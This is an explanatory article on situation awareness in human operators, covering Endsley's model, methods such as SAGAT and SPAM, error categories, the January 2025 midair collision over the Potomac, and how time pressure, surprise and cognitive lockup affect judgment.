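# Situation awareness under time pressure: why people lose it, and why having it is not always enough

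## What situation awareness is and how it is measured

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of the current situation. An operator here is anyone in control of something that keeps moving or changing. Much of the early work concerned fighter aircraft, and the idea has since spread to air traffic control, driving, hospitals, power-plant control rooms and computer security. Air traffic controllers call it "the picture". People tend to make bad decisions when they lose situation awareness. It is harder to explain why they sometimes fail to prevent harm even when they have it.

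The model of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s and 1990s is still the most widely used. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Suppose a driver is waiting to pull out of a side road onto a main road, and a van approaches from the left with its indicator flashing. At level 1, she notices the van and the indicator. At level 2, she works out that the van is probably about to turn into the side road, though its driver may have forgotten to cancel the signal after the last junction. At level 3, she judges where the van will be by the time her car is in its path. People do not have to finish one level before starting the next, since an expectation about the future often determines where they look first.

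Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, apply the same levels to an air traffic controller, who perceives where each aircraft is, comprehends where it is going and how the weather affects that, and projects whether any two courses will cross. They add that awareness requires knowing only what the task needs, not everything about the situation. The driver, for example, needs to know the van's speed but not its colour.

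### Awareness, decision and performance

In Endsley's model, a person becomes aware of the situation, decides what to do, and then does it. The action changes the situation, so the person has to look again. Separating these stages matters because each can go wrong when the others don't. A driver may see that a gap in traffic is too short and pull out anyway because she is late. Or she may judge the gap correctly, rightly decide to go, and stall the engine halfway across. Awareness can also fail without causing harm, as when a driver never looks left but crosses safely because nothing is coming.

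Outcomes are therefore poor evidence of awareness. Green and colleagues describe the link as probabilistic, meaning that good awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) reports a moderate association between awareness and task performance across 87 studies.

Awareness is also easy to confuse with the process of acquiring it. Awareness is a state, what the driver knows at a given moment, and she acquires it by looking left, listening and checking the mirror. Charles Billings of Ohio State University called that process "situation assessment" in his commentary on a conference whose papers appear in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). A person who looks harder does not always know more, and a single glance can be enough.

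A mental model is something else again. It is the driver's lasting knowledge of how things work: that a loaded van brakes slowly, that people forget to cancel their indicators. She brought it with her to the junction and will take it home afterwards. It does much of the work at levels 2 and 3, because without it a flashing light is only a flashing light. (Usage in the literature is loose here. Endsley herself has defined awareness as a mental model of the current state of the environment, so the phrase turns up with both meanings.)

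Billings used Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match the real situation completely. Attainable awareness is the most that a perfect observer could get from the available information, and actual awareness is what the person has. If expert operators regularly know less than they could, Billings argued, then either the system presents its information badly or their training has not taught them where to find it and how to read it. If even attainable awareness is too low, paying more attention will not help, and someone has to make more information available.

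### Time as part of the picture

Endsley's definition places the elements "within a volume of time and space", and time also matters at level 3, where the person projects the near future. At the junction, a van doing 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. If it is 60 metres away, it will arrive in a little over four seconds, and if the driver needs five to get clear, she has to know that to decide safely. If she knows that the van is there and will not turn, but has no idea how soon it will reach her, her awareness is incomplete because she lacks information she needs for the decision.

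The picture also goes out of date. Suppose she sees the van at 60 metres and then looks right for two seconds. The van is now at 32 metres. She judged the distance correctly, but it changed while she was checking the other direction. If she pulls out as though the van were still at 60 metres, she will be acting on a belief that is no longer true. An air traffic controller faces this problem constantly, because every aircraft on the screen has moved since the last look.

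*Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) describes an earlier study of chess players that shows how much anticipation matters in situation awareness. Comprehension of the current position separated novices from better players, but not intermediate players from masters. Questions about where the game was heading did separate those two groups.

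### Is there anything there to measure?

Some researchers attribute situation awareness to the whole system of people, tools and displays, so a crew and its instruments can have it together even if no one pilot has all of it. Others doubt that it is a separate thing in the mind. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) quotes the view that it is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Billings, who considered it an abstraction, warned against using it to explain errors, because the reasoning is circular if a crew's error is also the proof that they had lost awareness.

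Circular reasoning is a real danger in accident reports. One way to avoid it is to measure what people know separately from how well they perform. Researchers try to do this with two main objective methods, both of which use questions that have right and wrong answers.

### Freezing the task: SAGAT

Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Most of the work comes before anyone enters a simulator. Researchers interview experienced operators about their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires at each of the three levels, then use the results to write their questions. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a usable question is clear, is relevant to the operator's awareness, and leaves no doubt about whether an answer is right.

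Then the operator works through a simulated task. At an unpredictable moment, the researchers freeze the simulation, blank the displays, and ask questions that the operator answers from memory. A driver might be asked how many vehicles are behind, which of them is closing, and which will reach the junction first. The simulation then resumes until the next freeze. The researchers compare the answers with what was true when the simulation froze. The score is the share of correct answers. Researchers should calculate it separately for each question or level, since a good score on perception can otherwise hide a bad one on projection.

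Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes per run, each with about 10 to 15 questions and lasting no more than two minutes. There should be no freeze in the first three minutes, and freezes should be three to six minutes apart. Operators should have three to five practice runs first.

One objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. Controllers do not need to remember an aircraft's call sign if they know where to find it on the screen, and Durso and colleagues note that controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about things they could normally look up.

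### Asking while the task runs: SPAM

Francis Durso's group developed the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, in response to that complaint. The task keeps running and every display stays visible while the person answers questions. In the 1999 study, the controller's telephone line rang, and the controller picked up when ready. The experimenter read out a question with two possible answers, such as "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?", started a timer, and stopped it at the reply. Because controllers can look things up, most of their answers are right, and they differ mainly in how fast they answer. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to look, replies quickly. Researchers usually treat the time a person takes to accept the question as a separate measure of how busy that person is. In this study, the controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and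 about four more to answer.

SPAM lets people choose when to answer, so they can put off the question until things calm down. It may therefore miss the moments when awareness is under most strain.

Durso and colleagues tested SAGAT, SPAM and a self-rating on the same twelve controllers, all instructors, who averaged almost 19 years in air traffic control. Each controller worked one half-hour run of simulated traffic with each method. Half of the SAGAT and SPAM questions concerned the present and half the future. At the end of each run, an expert counted the control actions still outstanding, so a low count meant efficient work. In the SAGAT run, controllers who got more of the future questions right left fewer actions undone, but those who got more of the present questions right left more undone. The four who did well on the present questions and badly on the future ones left 24 actions on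 average, and the two with the opposite pattern left 8.

This evidence is limited because the groups had only four and two people, and the study used a light version of SAGAT, with one question per freeze and six per run. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who writes SAGAT questions, because using only questions about the present could reverse the ranking of these controllers.

### Asking people to rate themselves

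Self-ratings take far less work, because nobody has to stop a simulator or interview experts for weeks. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had to spare, and how well they understood what was going on. The same questions suit different jobs, such as flying and nursing.

People can't lower their self-ratings to account for something they never noticed, such as a van. Moens and colleagues report that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. SART ratings do vary with people's confidence and workload. The outcome can also influence them, so that someone who did well by luck remembers having understood the situation.

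Durso's controllers rated their own understanding at an average of 44 on a scale that ended at 51, and those who gave higher ratings left more actions undone. Perhaps they were bad judges of their own knowledge. Durso and colleagues also suggest that the controllers took "understanding" to mean understanding the present, and that they may have understood the present well but, as a result, understood less about what was coming.

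Self-ratings measure how confident operators are in their own awareness. This is useful to know because operators who realise that their understanding is incomplete have a reason to look again, while those who are confidently wrong do not. But a designer who uses self-ratings to show that a new display improves awareness may only have shown that people like the display.

### Where the measures stand

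Moens and colleagues reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. They call SAGAT the current gold standard. In 85.5% of 152 studies, it detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, but that group also excluded studies with inadequate samples, which would raise the figure by itself. The figure for SPAM was 64%.

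These percentages need some care because they come from reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT. Moens and colleagues acknowledge this, but respond that the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. That eases concern about the data more than about how Endsley counted the results. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that Endsley had averaged only the statistically significant correlations between awareness and performance, which gave 0.46, while all the reported results together gave 0.29. Their critique does not cover the sensitivity percentages, but those are also based on counts of studies that found a difference, so they don't show how large the differences were.

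Reviewers disagree on whether SAGAT predicts performance better than SPAM. Moens and colleagues conclude that it does, while Green and colleagues read the meta-analyses as showing that the two predict it about equally well. Even Endsley's averages were close, at 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, so the main argument for SAGAT is its sensitivity.

Measuring situation awareness may also interfere with the task or change the awareness being measured. None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or workload, even though it freezes the task, whereas 6 of 15 found that SPAM did. These results don't settle whether the questions change awareness itself by drawing people's attention to things they had ignored, but there is some evidence that they can. In *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), psychology students with no experience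 of air traffic control took a telephone call with three questions every two minutes. The questions affected how they handled the traffic during that run, but only students who had been asked solely about the future carried their strategy over into the next run.

Fewer measures are available outside the simulator, because nobody can freeze a motorway or an operation in progress. Eye trackers can run during real work, but they record where a person looks, which gives evidence about level 1 but little about how the person interpreted what they saw. Expert observers can rate behaviour, and hospitals often use them, but they agree with one another less about awareness than about skills they can see, such as communication. After an accident, investigators usually have no score and have to work out what the operator knew from recordings, control inputs and survivors' memories.

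## How wrong or incomplete awareness leads to wrong decisions

People can reason well and still cause harm if they are wrong about the situation. Suppose the driver at the junction needs five seconds to get clear, so her rule is to pull out only if nothing will reach her in that time. The rule is good, but she can apply it only to the traffic she knows about, based on how fast she thinks it is moving. If she is wrong about either, following the rule carefully can put her in front of the van.

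### Where the picture goes wrong

At level 1, she may not perceive the van. A hedge may hide it, in which case looking harder won't help. It may be in view but hard to see, like a grey van without lights in fog. Or it may be in plain view while she watches a cyclist on the other side. In each case she believes the road is empty, so by her rule she should go.

She can also see the van but misjudge its speed. At 60 metres and 50 km/h, it will reach her in a little over four seconds, but if she thinks it is doing 30, she will believe she has seven. Or she may judge its speed correctly, then turn to answer a passenger and forget the van.

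At level 2, a driver has the facts but misunderstands them. A new driver who doesn't know that people leave their indicators on will assume that a van with a flashing indicator is about to turn, because her mental model is incomplete. A visitor from a country where drivers give way to traffic from the right may have a good mental model, but of other roads. She sees the van on her left, expects it to stop for her, and goes. A local driver may go because every van she has met at this junction turned off into the side road. She has filled a gap in her knowledge with what is usually true, a habit that works on most days and is hard to notice.

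The order in which facts arrive can also change how people interpret them. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a study for the US Air Force, cites an experiment with officers who operated Patriot air-defence missiles. Their decisions to engage differed by up to a factor of five depending on the order in which they received the information.

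In a level 3 error, she perceives and understands the situation but wrongly predicts the next few seconds, often by assuming that things will carry on as they are. A van 75 metres away at a steady 50 km/h will take 5.4 seconds to arrive, so her rule allows her to go. If its driver accelerates briskly, it will arrive in just over four seconds.

### How often each failure turns up

Debra Jones and Mica Endsley tried to count these failures in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996). They searched for the term "situational awareness" in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA-run database of confidential incident reports from pilots and controllers. They then sorted the 262 errors they found by level and cause.

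| Level | Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person did not monitor or observe available information | 35.1% |
| 1 | Information was not available | 13.0% |
| 1 | Information was hard to detect or tell apart | 11.1% |
| 1 | Person misperceived it | 8.7% |
| 1 | Person forgot it | 8.4% |
| 2 | Mental model was missing or poor | 6.9% |
| 2 | Person used the wrong mental model | 6.5% |
| 2 | Person relied too much on what is usually true | 4.6% |
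| 2 | Other | 2.3% |
| 3 | All causes | 3.4% |

Level 1 accounts for 76% of the errors and level 2 for 20%. Failing to look at available information is the largest single cause and accounts for more errors than levels 2 and 3 combined.

The 76% includes errors that pilots made because nobody gave them the information or because it was there but hard to detect, so not all of it can be put down to inattention. These two causes account for 24% of all the errors. Better attention would not prevent the first kind and might do little to prevent the second. People may also fail to look because other work is more pressing or because stress has narrowed their attention, so even the 35% needs an explanation.

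The reports are also voluntary, and people can't report what they never noticed, so a database of them will tend to miss the most complete failures of awareness. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found a large gap between pilots' reports and radar data near Reagan National Airport in Washington. According to its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes there from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. Radar data for 2018 to 2025 showed helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of airplanes 5.6 times a month on average. The comparison is rough, because pilots also filed reports through other systems and some of the encounters on radar were probably under control.

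The 3.4% also doesn't show that people are good at projection. A driver who has missed the van can't project where it will be, but if the analyst records only the point at which her awareness first failed, that error counts as level 1. The small figure also fits poorly with Durso's finding that controllers' knowledge of the future was a better sign of efficient work than their knowledge of the present. The percentages are best read as a list of causes that occur and a rough guide to which ones people report most.

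### Being wrong and being sure

How much harm a wrong picture does depends partly on how far the person trusts it. Endsley and Jones discuss four combinations:

- **Accurate and confident.** The driver knows where the van is, trusts what she knows, and acts well.
- **Accurate but unsure.** She knows where the van is but doubts herself. She looks again and wastes a safe gap.
- **Inaccurate and unsure.** She has the wrong picture but suspects it, so she holds back and looks again, which may save her.
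- **Inaccurate but confident.** She pulls out in front of the van.

Endsley and Jones consider the last of these, confidence in a false picture, the most dangerous, because confident people act boldly and others who see their confidence tend to go along with them. Contrary evidence may not change a false picture once someone has formed it. In their example, the German command in 1944 had information pointing to a landing in Normandy but still believed the invasion would come at Calais, partly because the Allies had invented an army corps to support that belief.

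Some experimental evidence supports the value of doubting one's own awareness. In a 1990 study of simulated air combat that Endsley and Jones cite, pilots with poor awareness did not necessarily perform badly if they realised it was poor and flew more cautiously.

The ranking holds only if hesitating does little harm. Endsley and Jones point out that in battle, waiting for certainty can do more harm than acting on part of the facts. People in control of a moving vehicle also can't really choose not to act. If a pilot carries on as before while working out what is happening, the aircraft keeps moving.

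### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was a CRJ700 arriving from Wichita. The helicopter, call sign PAT25, was on an annual evaluation flight with night vision goggles. The pilot under evaluation was flying, and an instructor pilot beside her handled the radio.

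A single controller was handling airplanes and helicopters on separate radio frequencies, so each crew could hear him but not the other crew's replies.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Most arriving airplanes were flying straight in from the south to runway 1. To make room for departures, the controller had asked flight 5342 to circle to runway 33 instead, and the approach to that runway crosses Route 4. The NTSB calculated that even a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would be only about 75 feet below a jet on that approach.

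#### What the helicopter crew believed

The controller first told the helicopter crew about the jet 117 seconds before the collision. He said it was a CRJ just south of the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet, circling to runway 33, but radio interference blocked the word "circling". The instructor replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and requested visual separation, which the controller approved. Visual separation makes the pilot responsible for seeing the other aircraft and keeping clear of it.

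The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. It was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching in the dark, and through goggles it would have looked like one point of light in a tight cluster. The board thought his answer was probably automatic. In the previous 47 seconds he had reported the helicopter's position, coached the pilot on the pedals, told her when to turn, corrected her altitude and pointed out a crane. Visual separation was also the quickest way through the airspace. Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered such calls before seeing the traffic if he knew it was far away.

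Six seconds before impact, the instructor asked the pilot to come left because they were out towards the middle of the river, and added, "I think that's why he's asking". This is the best evidence of what he believed. Moving left would have taken them further from airplanes approaching runway 1, but the CRJ was also to their left. Only 5–7% of northbound arrivals had used runway 33 in the previous year, so the board inferred that he thought the CRJ was heading for runway 1. In Jones and Endsley's terms, he had relied on what is usually true.

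The instructor had one more chance to correct his understanding seventeen seconds before the collision, when the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Bramble, 2026), a presentation by NTSB staff, reports that the crew could hear only "PAT" and "CRJ". The controller could not have known this. The instructor answered that he had an aircraft in sight and again requested visual separation.

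The crew were probably also wrong about their altitude. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, but the helicopter's barometric altimeter, which works out altitude from air pressure, probably read about 100 feet too low. The altimeter wasn't faulty, but the errors that the specifications allow, in the instrument and in how airflow around the helicopter affects the pressure reading, can add up to more than 100 feet. The crew were trying to stay below the limit, as the instructor's earlier instruction to descend shows, and they probably thought they had succeeded. Most of the Army pilots the board interviewed also wrongly assumed that staying below the limit kept them clear of airplanes using the airport.

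#### What the jet's crew believed

The jet's crew knew much less about the helicopter than the helicopter's crew knew about the jet. The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. Their charts didn't show the helicopter routes, and they couldn't hear the instructor's position report.

The pilots' collision avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact. The airline's procedure for this kind of advisory was to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre on the advisory alone. The captain was hand-flying the turn onto final approach. The first officer was checking the approach and probably watching an airplane take off from the intersecting runway. For another nine seconds, the helicopter's lights were among the city's lights, and the helicopter hardly moved in the windscreen because the two aircraft were on a collision course.

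The same system can also issue instructions to climb or descend, but it suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent to avoid nuisance alerts near airports. So the crew heard nothing more urgent. Bramble reports that only one of the five PSA pilots investigators asked could give the altitude limit that applied here, and thinks the crew were probably unaware of how serious the conflict was until just before impact. They pulled up about one second before the collision.

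#### What the controller believed

The controller told investigators that he expected the helicopter crew to see the jet and pass behind it. He also wrongly projected that the jet would land before the helicopter reached the jet's approach path. He had meant to go back and tell the jet's crew about the helicopter, but other aircraft kept him busy. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, five of them helicopters. He spent 60% of the last two minutes before the collision speaking or listening on the radio.

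A conflict alert, which warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close, began 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and about six seconds later he asked PAT25 whether it had the CRJ in sight. These alerts were common at this tower. One could be heard in the background of 18 of his transmissions in the previous half hour, and in research cited by the NTSB, 81–87% of alerts were nuisance alerts. This alert also looked and sounded the same as one for aircraft on diverging paths.

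The controller noticed that the helicopter was far closer to the jet than it should have been. The board thought he should then have issued a safety alert to both crews, giving each the other's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. Instead he asked the instructor a question, which took less thought but didn't tell the instructor where to look. The instructor's answer seemed to confirm that everything was in order.

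#### The alerts that came and the ones that could have

The NTSB simulated what other equipment would have done. The table includes ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions so that others can display them.

| Seconds before collision | What happened | What other equipment could have given |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | Controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet and approves visual separation | |
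| 59 | | An ADS-B display in the jet announces traffic ahead, low, at three miles |
| 48 | | The helicopter crew's tablets announce traffic ahead, two miles away and 500 feet above |
| 35 | | The jet's ADS-B display gives a second alert, at two miles |
| About 27 | | A newer collision avoidance system in the jet gives a traffic advisory |
| 26 | Conflict alert begins in the tower | |
| 20 | Controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight | |
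| 19 | Jet's crew hear "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 17 | Controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but the crew don't hear it | |
| 15 | Instructor again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation | |
| 6 | Instructor asks the pilot to come left | |
| 1 | Jet's crew pull up | |

Some of the missing alerts could more realistically have been provided than others. No ADS-B display was approved for installation in a CRJ700 at the time. The tablets were on board the helicopter, but the pilots' helmets couldn't receive the tablets' audio, the cabin was too loud to hear it otherwise, and Army pilots didn't normally look at the tablets when flying this low.

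An order to climb or descend might have helped the jet's crew most, because they would not have needed to find the helicopter first. In simulations that allowed the newer system to give such orders down to 300 feet, the risk of a near miss (passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) was more than 90% lower than with the existing system. The simulations assumed that the pilots obeyed within five seconds.

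#### How one false belief supported another

Each person was following a reasonable rule. The instructor's rule was to keep clear of the traffic he had reported, but he was probably watching the wrong airplane. The controller's rule was to leave separation to a pilot who says he can see the other aircraft, and this pilot had said so twice. The rule for the jet's crew was to look for the traffic and continue the landing unless they saw a threat or received an order.

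The instructor's confident reply also affected the controller, much as Endsley and Jones describe. The jet's crew could then hear the controller's approval. If they were listening, they would have concluded that the helicopter's crew could see the jet.

The four combinations of accuracy and confidence don't quite fit the instructor, because a person can be unsure of one part of a situation and confidently wrong about the part that matters. The board thought he was probably unsure which airplane was the CRJ. But he seems not to have doubted that it was somewhere to the south and no danger to him, and the controller heard only that confidence.

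#### What the board could not establish

All the pilots died, so the board had to infer what they saw partly from what they said on the cockpit recording. It concluded that the instructor had not identified the jet when he first said he had, but said only that he "likely" picked out the wrong target. It could not measure the exact error in this helicopter's altimeter, so it relied on the flight data and on tests of similar helicopters.

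The NTSB also could not determine whether the jet's crew had taken in the controller's transmissions to the helicopter, whether they knew about the helicopter routes, or whether the helicopter pilots had received specific training on the airport's traffic patterns. Nobody knows whether the tablets were switched on. The supervisor had enough staff to assign a separate helicopter controller, but the board could say only that one "might" have given PAT25 an earlier and more useful warning.

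### Is "loss of situation awareness" an explanation?

The first cause the board gave was the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach. Others were the air traffic system's reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew about altimeter error. The board also listed the tower team's "loss of situation awareness and degraded performance" under high workload.

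The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has long objected to findings that an operator lost situation awareness, including in *The Danger of Losing Situation Awareness* (2015). Investigators know the outcome, so they know which facts mattered. If the operator lacked one of them, they call this a loss of situation awareness. For Dekker, that means only that the investigators now know more than the operator did then. He also objects that the phrase suggests the operator's mind was empty, when people always have some understanding of what is going on. He thinks investigators should ask what that understanding was and why it made sense at the time.

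Endsley and other defenders of the concept reply that researchers can measure awareness without knowing the outcome, as they do with SAGAT, and that a person with a poor score may still finish the run safely. They also say that investigators who find poor awareness should look for its causes rather than stop at blaming the operator. Investigators can use Jones and Endsley's categories to do this, and several of those categories involve the design of the system.

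Dekker's argument is the stronger one in the controller's case. The board's list of causes would explain just as much without the words "loss of situation awareness". High workload and the lack of any method for assessing risk as it built up would still have led to poor priorities, incomplete warnings and no safety alerts. The word "loss" is also misleading, because the controller noticed the two aircraft converging and spoke to the helicopter 20 seconds before impact. He was wrong about whether its crew could see the jet, but a pilot had told him they could.

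In another staff presentation, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) describes the controller's expectation that the crew had the jet in sight as "not valid". Although that judgment may reflect hindsight, the practice behind the expectation was open to criticism before the accident. In November 2024, federal inspectors had watched controllers at this tower tell the pilots of arriving airplanes that helicopter crews had them in sight before those crews had said so. This is good evidence of a risky habit at the tower, though it doesn't show that this controller should have doubted this pilot.

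Endsley's side has a stronger case with the helicopter crew, because the board said what the crew probably believed, as Dekker asks, rather than only that they lacked awareness. Most of the board's evidence also doesn't depend on the collision. The missing word, the blocked instruction, the quick reply and the remark about coming left are all in the recordings, and other helicopters in the same battalion showed a similar altimeter error in tests. If PAT25 had passed safely under the jet, an investigator with the same recordings and test results could still have concluded that the crew were wrong about the jet's position and their own altitude.

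But at one point the board argued backwards from the outcome. It reasoned that because the instructor didn't see the jet in the last 30 seconds, he probably hadn't searched to his left, and so it hadn't occurred to him that the jet might be there. He may instead have glanced left and missed it, since the board had also shown how hard the jet was to pick out against the city lights. His remark about coming left is much better evidence of what he believed, because he made it before anyone knew there would be a collision.

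## What time pressure does to awareness and judgment

A person is under time pressure when a task needs most of the time available for it. Schreuder and Mioch's *The effect of time pressure and task completion* (2011) cites an estimate that people begin to feel this pressure when the task needs more than 70% of that time. At 85%, they often do parts of the task badly or leave them out.

People can also feel short of time when they are not. The driver at the junction may hurry if the driver behind her hoots, although the van will arrive no sooner. Schreuder and Mioch cite research in which merely believing that time was short made people perform worse.

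### Looking less, looking narrowly and settling early

The simplest way to save time is to collect less information, as when the driver looks left once instead of twice. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) had people choose between gambles on a computer and recorded which facts they looked up about each one. With only 15 seconds to choose, people looked things up faster and spent more of their time on the facts they thought most important.

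That second change is a narrowing of attention. People drop whatever seems marginal, so the driver may watch the van closely and never check for a cyclist on her right. In 1959, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people use fewer cues as they become more aroused. They stop using irrelevant cues first, which may help them, and then start to miss ones they need.

Narrowing attention under time pressure isn't always a mistake. In computer simulations, Payne and colleagues found that a simple rule using only the most important facts often led to better choices under a deadline than a thorough method that ran out of time. Narrowing goes wrong when something important looks unimportant. It can also affect what people tell each other. According to work that Schreuder and Mioch cite, groups under time pressure take in all the information but discuss only what seems especially relevant.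 A crew member may therefore know the crucial fact and not mention it.

Premature closure means settling on an explanation before checking the alternatives. The driver sees the flashing indicator, decides that the van is turning, and stops checking whether it is slowing down. She may still see that its speed hasn't changed, but she no longer treats this as a reason to doubt that it is turning. More time will help a driver who has looked too little, but it may not help one who has made up her mind unless something prompts her to reconsider.

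### Stress and working memory

Working memory holds a few things in mind for some seconds while a person uses them. The driver needs it to remember where the van was while she looks right, and to compare two explanations of what the van is doing. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*, pooled many experiments and found that acute stress impaired working memory and made people less able to switch from one way of thinking to another, though the average effects were modest. One explanation is that worrying takes up some of the capacity the task needs. Watching the clock may do the same.

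Time pressure and stress often occur together, but people can experience one without the other, as when they do a timed crossword or wait for an operation.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a rapid physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected. A fault that develops slowly can surprise a pilot without startling her.

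Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, argue that startle and surprise do harm in different ways. Startle causes a burst of stress, while surprise leaves a person with an interpretation that no longer fits the situation. Replacing that interpretation takes effort when the person needs to act.

Researchers tested the effect of surprise on 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator, using an aerodynamic stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the most important step in recovering is to push the nose down. The pilots had a briefing and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced the same test stall twice. One time, the pilot knew the stall would happen when the aircraft crossed a landmark. The other time, the pilot believed that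 the stall exercises were over and that an experiment on spatial disorientation had begun. When that stall started, the pilot was looking away from the flight displays to give a rating on a sickness scale.

Of the 20 pilots, 16 began by pushing the nose down, as the procedure required, when they expected the stall, but only 6 did when it surprised them. Fourteen pilots followed fewer of the four steps the researchers scored when the stall was a surprise, and none followed more. The pilots' ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, but their ratings of anxiety rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that pilots can fail to follow a procedure they practised minutes earlier without being badly frightened.

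The surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, but some of that delay must come from looking away. Looking away may also have affected what they did first, because one wing might have dropped by the time they looked back, which would tempt a pilot to level the wings before lowering the nose. All of them recovered safely, though they lost almost 200 feet more altitude on average when surprised. The extra loss could matter a great deal just after take-off, though it matters little at cruising altitude.

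### Staying with the wrong task

Cognitive lockup is the tendency to deal with problems one at a time and stay with the current one even when another is more urgent. The standard example is Eastern Air Lines flight 401 in 1972. The crew broke off a landing because of a landing gear problem, put the aircraft on autopilot and worked on the problem. They missed signs that they were losing height, including an altitude alarm, and most of the people on board died.

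Mioch, Looije and Neerincx (2010) made time pressure one of the two factors in their model of lockup. Schreuder and Mioch tested its effect on 46 people, most of them students or research staff, who fought fires on a simulated ship. To put out a fire, participants asked up to four questions about it and then chose the right action. In the test runs, a second, more urgent fire broke out while they were dealing with the first, and anyone who finished the first would fail to put out the second. Under high time pressure, they had 20 or 25 seconds to put out the first fire, which took most of that time, while under low time pressure they had 55 seconds.

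People were more likely to finish the first fire before turning to the urgent one when they were closer to finishing it. They did so in 43% of runs when the urgent fire appeared after three questions, compared with 11% when it appeared after one. The deadline made no detectable difference.

Jipp, Möhlenbrink and colleagues (2011), in *Does Cognitive Lockup Depend on the Situation, on the Person*, found the opposite with pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. During a landing approach, one of the autopilots failed and then the runway changed. When both events came later, leaving less time to prepare for the new runway, the pilots showed more cognitive lockup and flew less accurately. Pilots also differed in how the situation affected them.

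The pilots' task was more realistic, but it measured lockup less directly. Jipp and colleagues recorded how far the aircraft strayed from its route, and a pilot with too much to do could stray without being stuck on one task. The ship experiment measured directly whether people switched tasks, but it used a fixed deadline, and Schreuder and Mioch accept that a deadline that changes as events unfold might have a different effect. They also describe an earlier experiment on ship emergencies in which overloaded people switched between tasks too often. It is therefore unclear whether time pressure causes lockup. There is better evidence that people stick with a nearly finished task, since an earlier series of experiments found the same thing.

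### How much accuracy a faster decision costs

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978, describes how people trade accuracy for speed. Suppose the driver is deciding whether the van is turning off or driving on. She gets a little evidence every moment, some of it misleading. The model adds this evidence to a running total that starts at zero. If the total reaches the threshold at +*a* first, she chooses the right answer, and if it reaches the one at −*a* first, she chooses the wrong one.

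The total moves towards the right answer at an average rate *v*, called the drift, while random noise of size *s* pushes it up and down. A high threshold means that she demands a lot of evidence before deciding. Two formulas follow:

- error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*/*s*²))
- mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²)

When the drift *v*, the noise *s* and the threshold are all 1, the error rate is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, and the mean decision time is tanh(1), or 0.76 units. The table shows how both change when the threshold or the drift changes and the noise stays at 1.

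| Driver | Drift *v* | Threshold *a* | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| In a hurry | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| Very careful | 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 2% |
| Ordinary care in fog | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 27% |
| Expert in a hurry | 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 12% |

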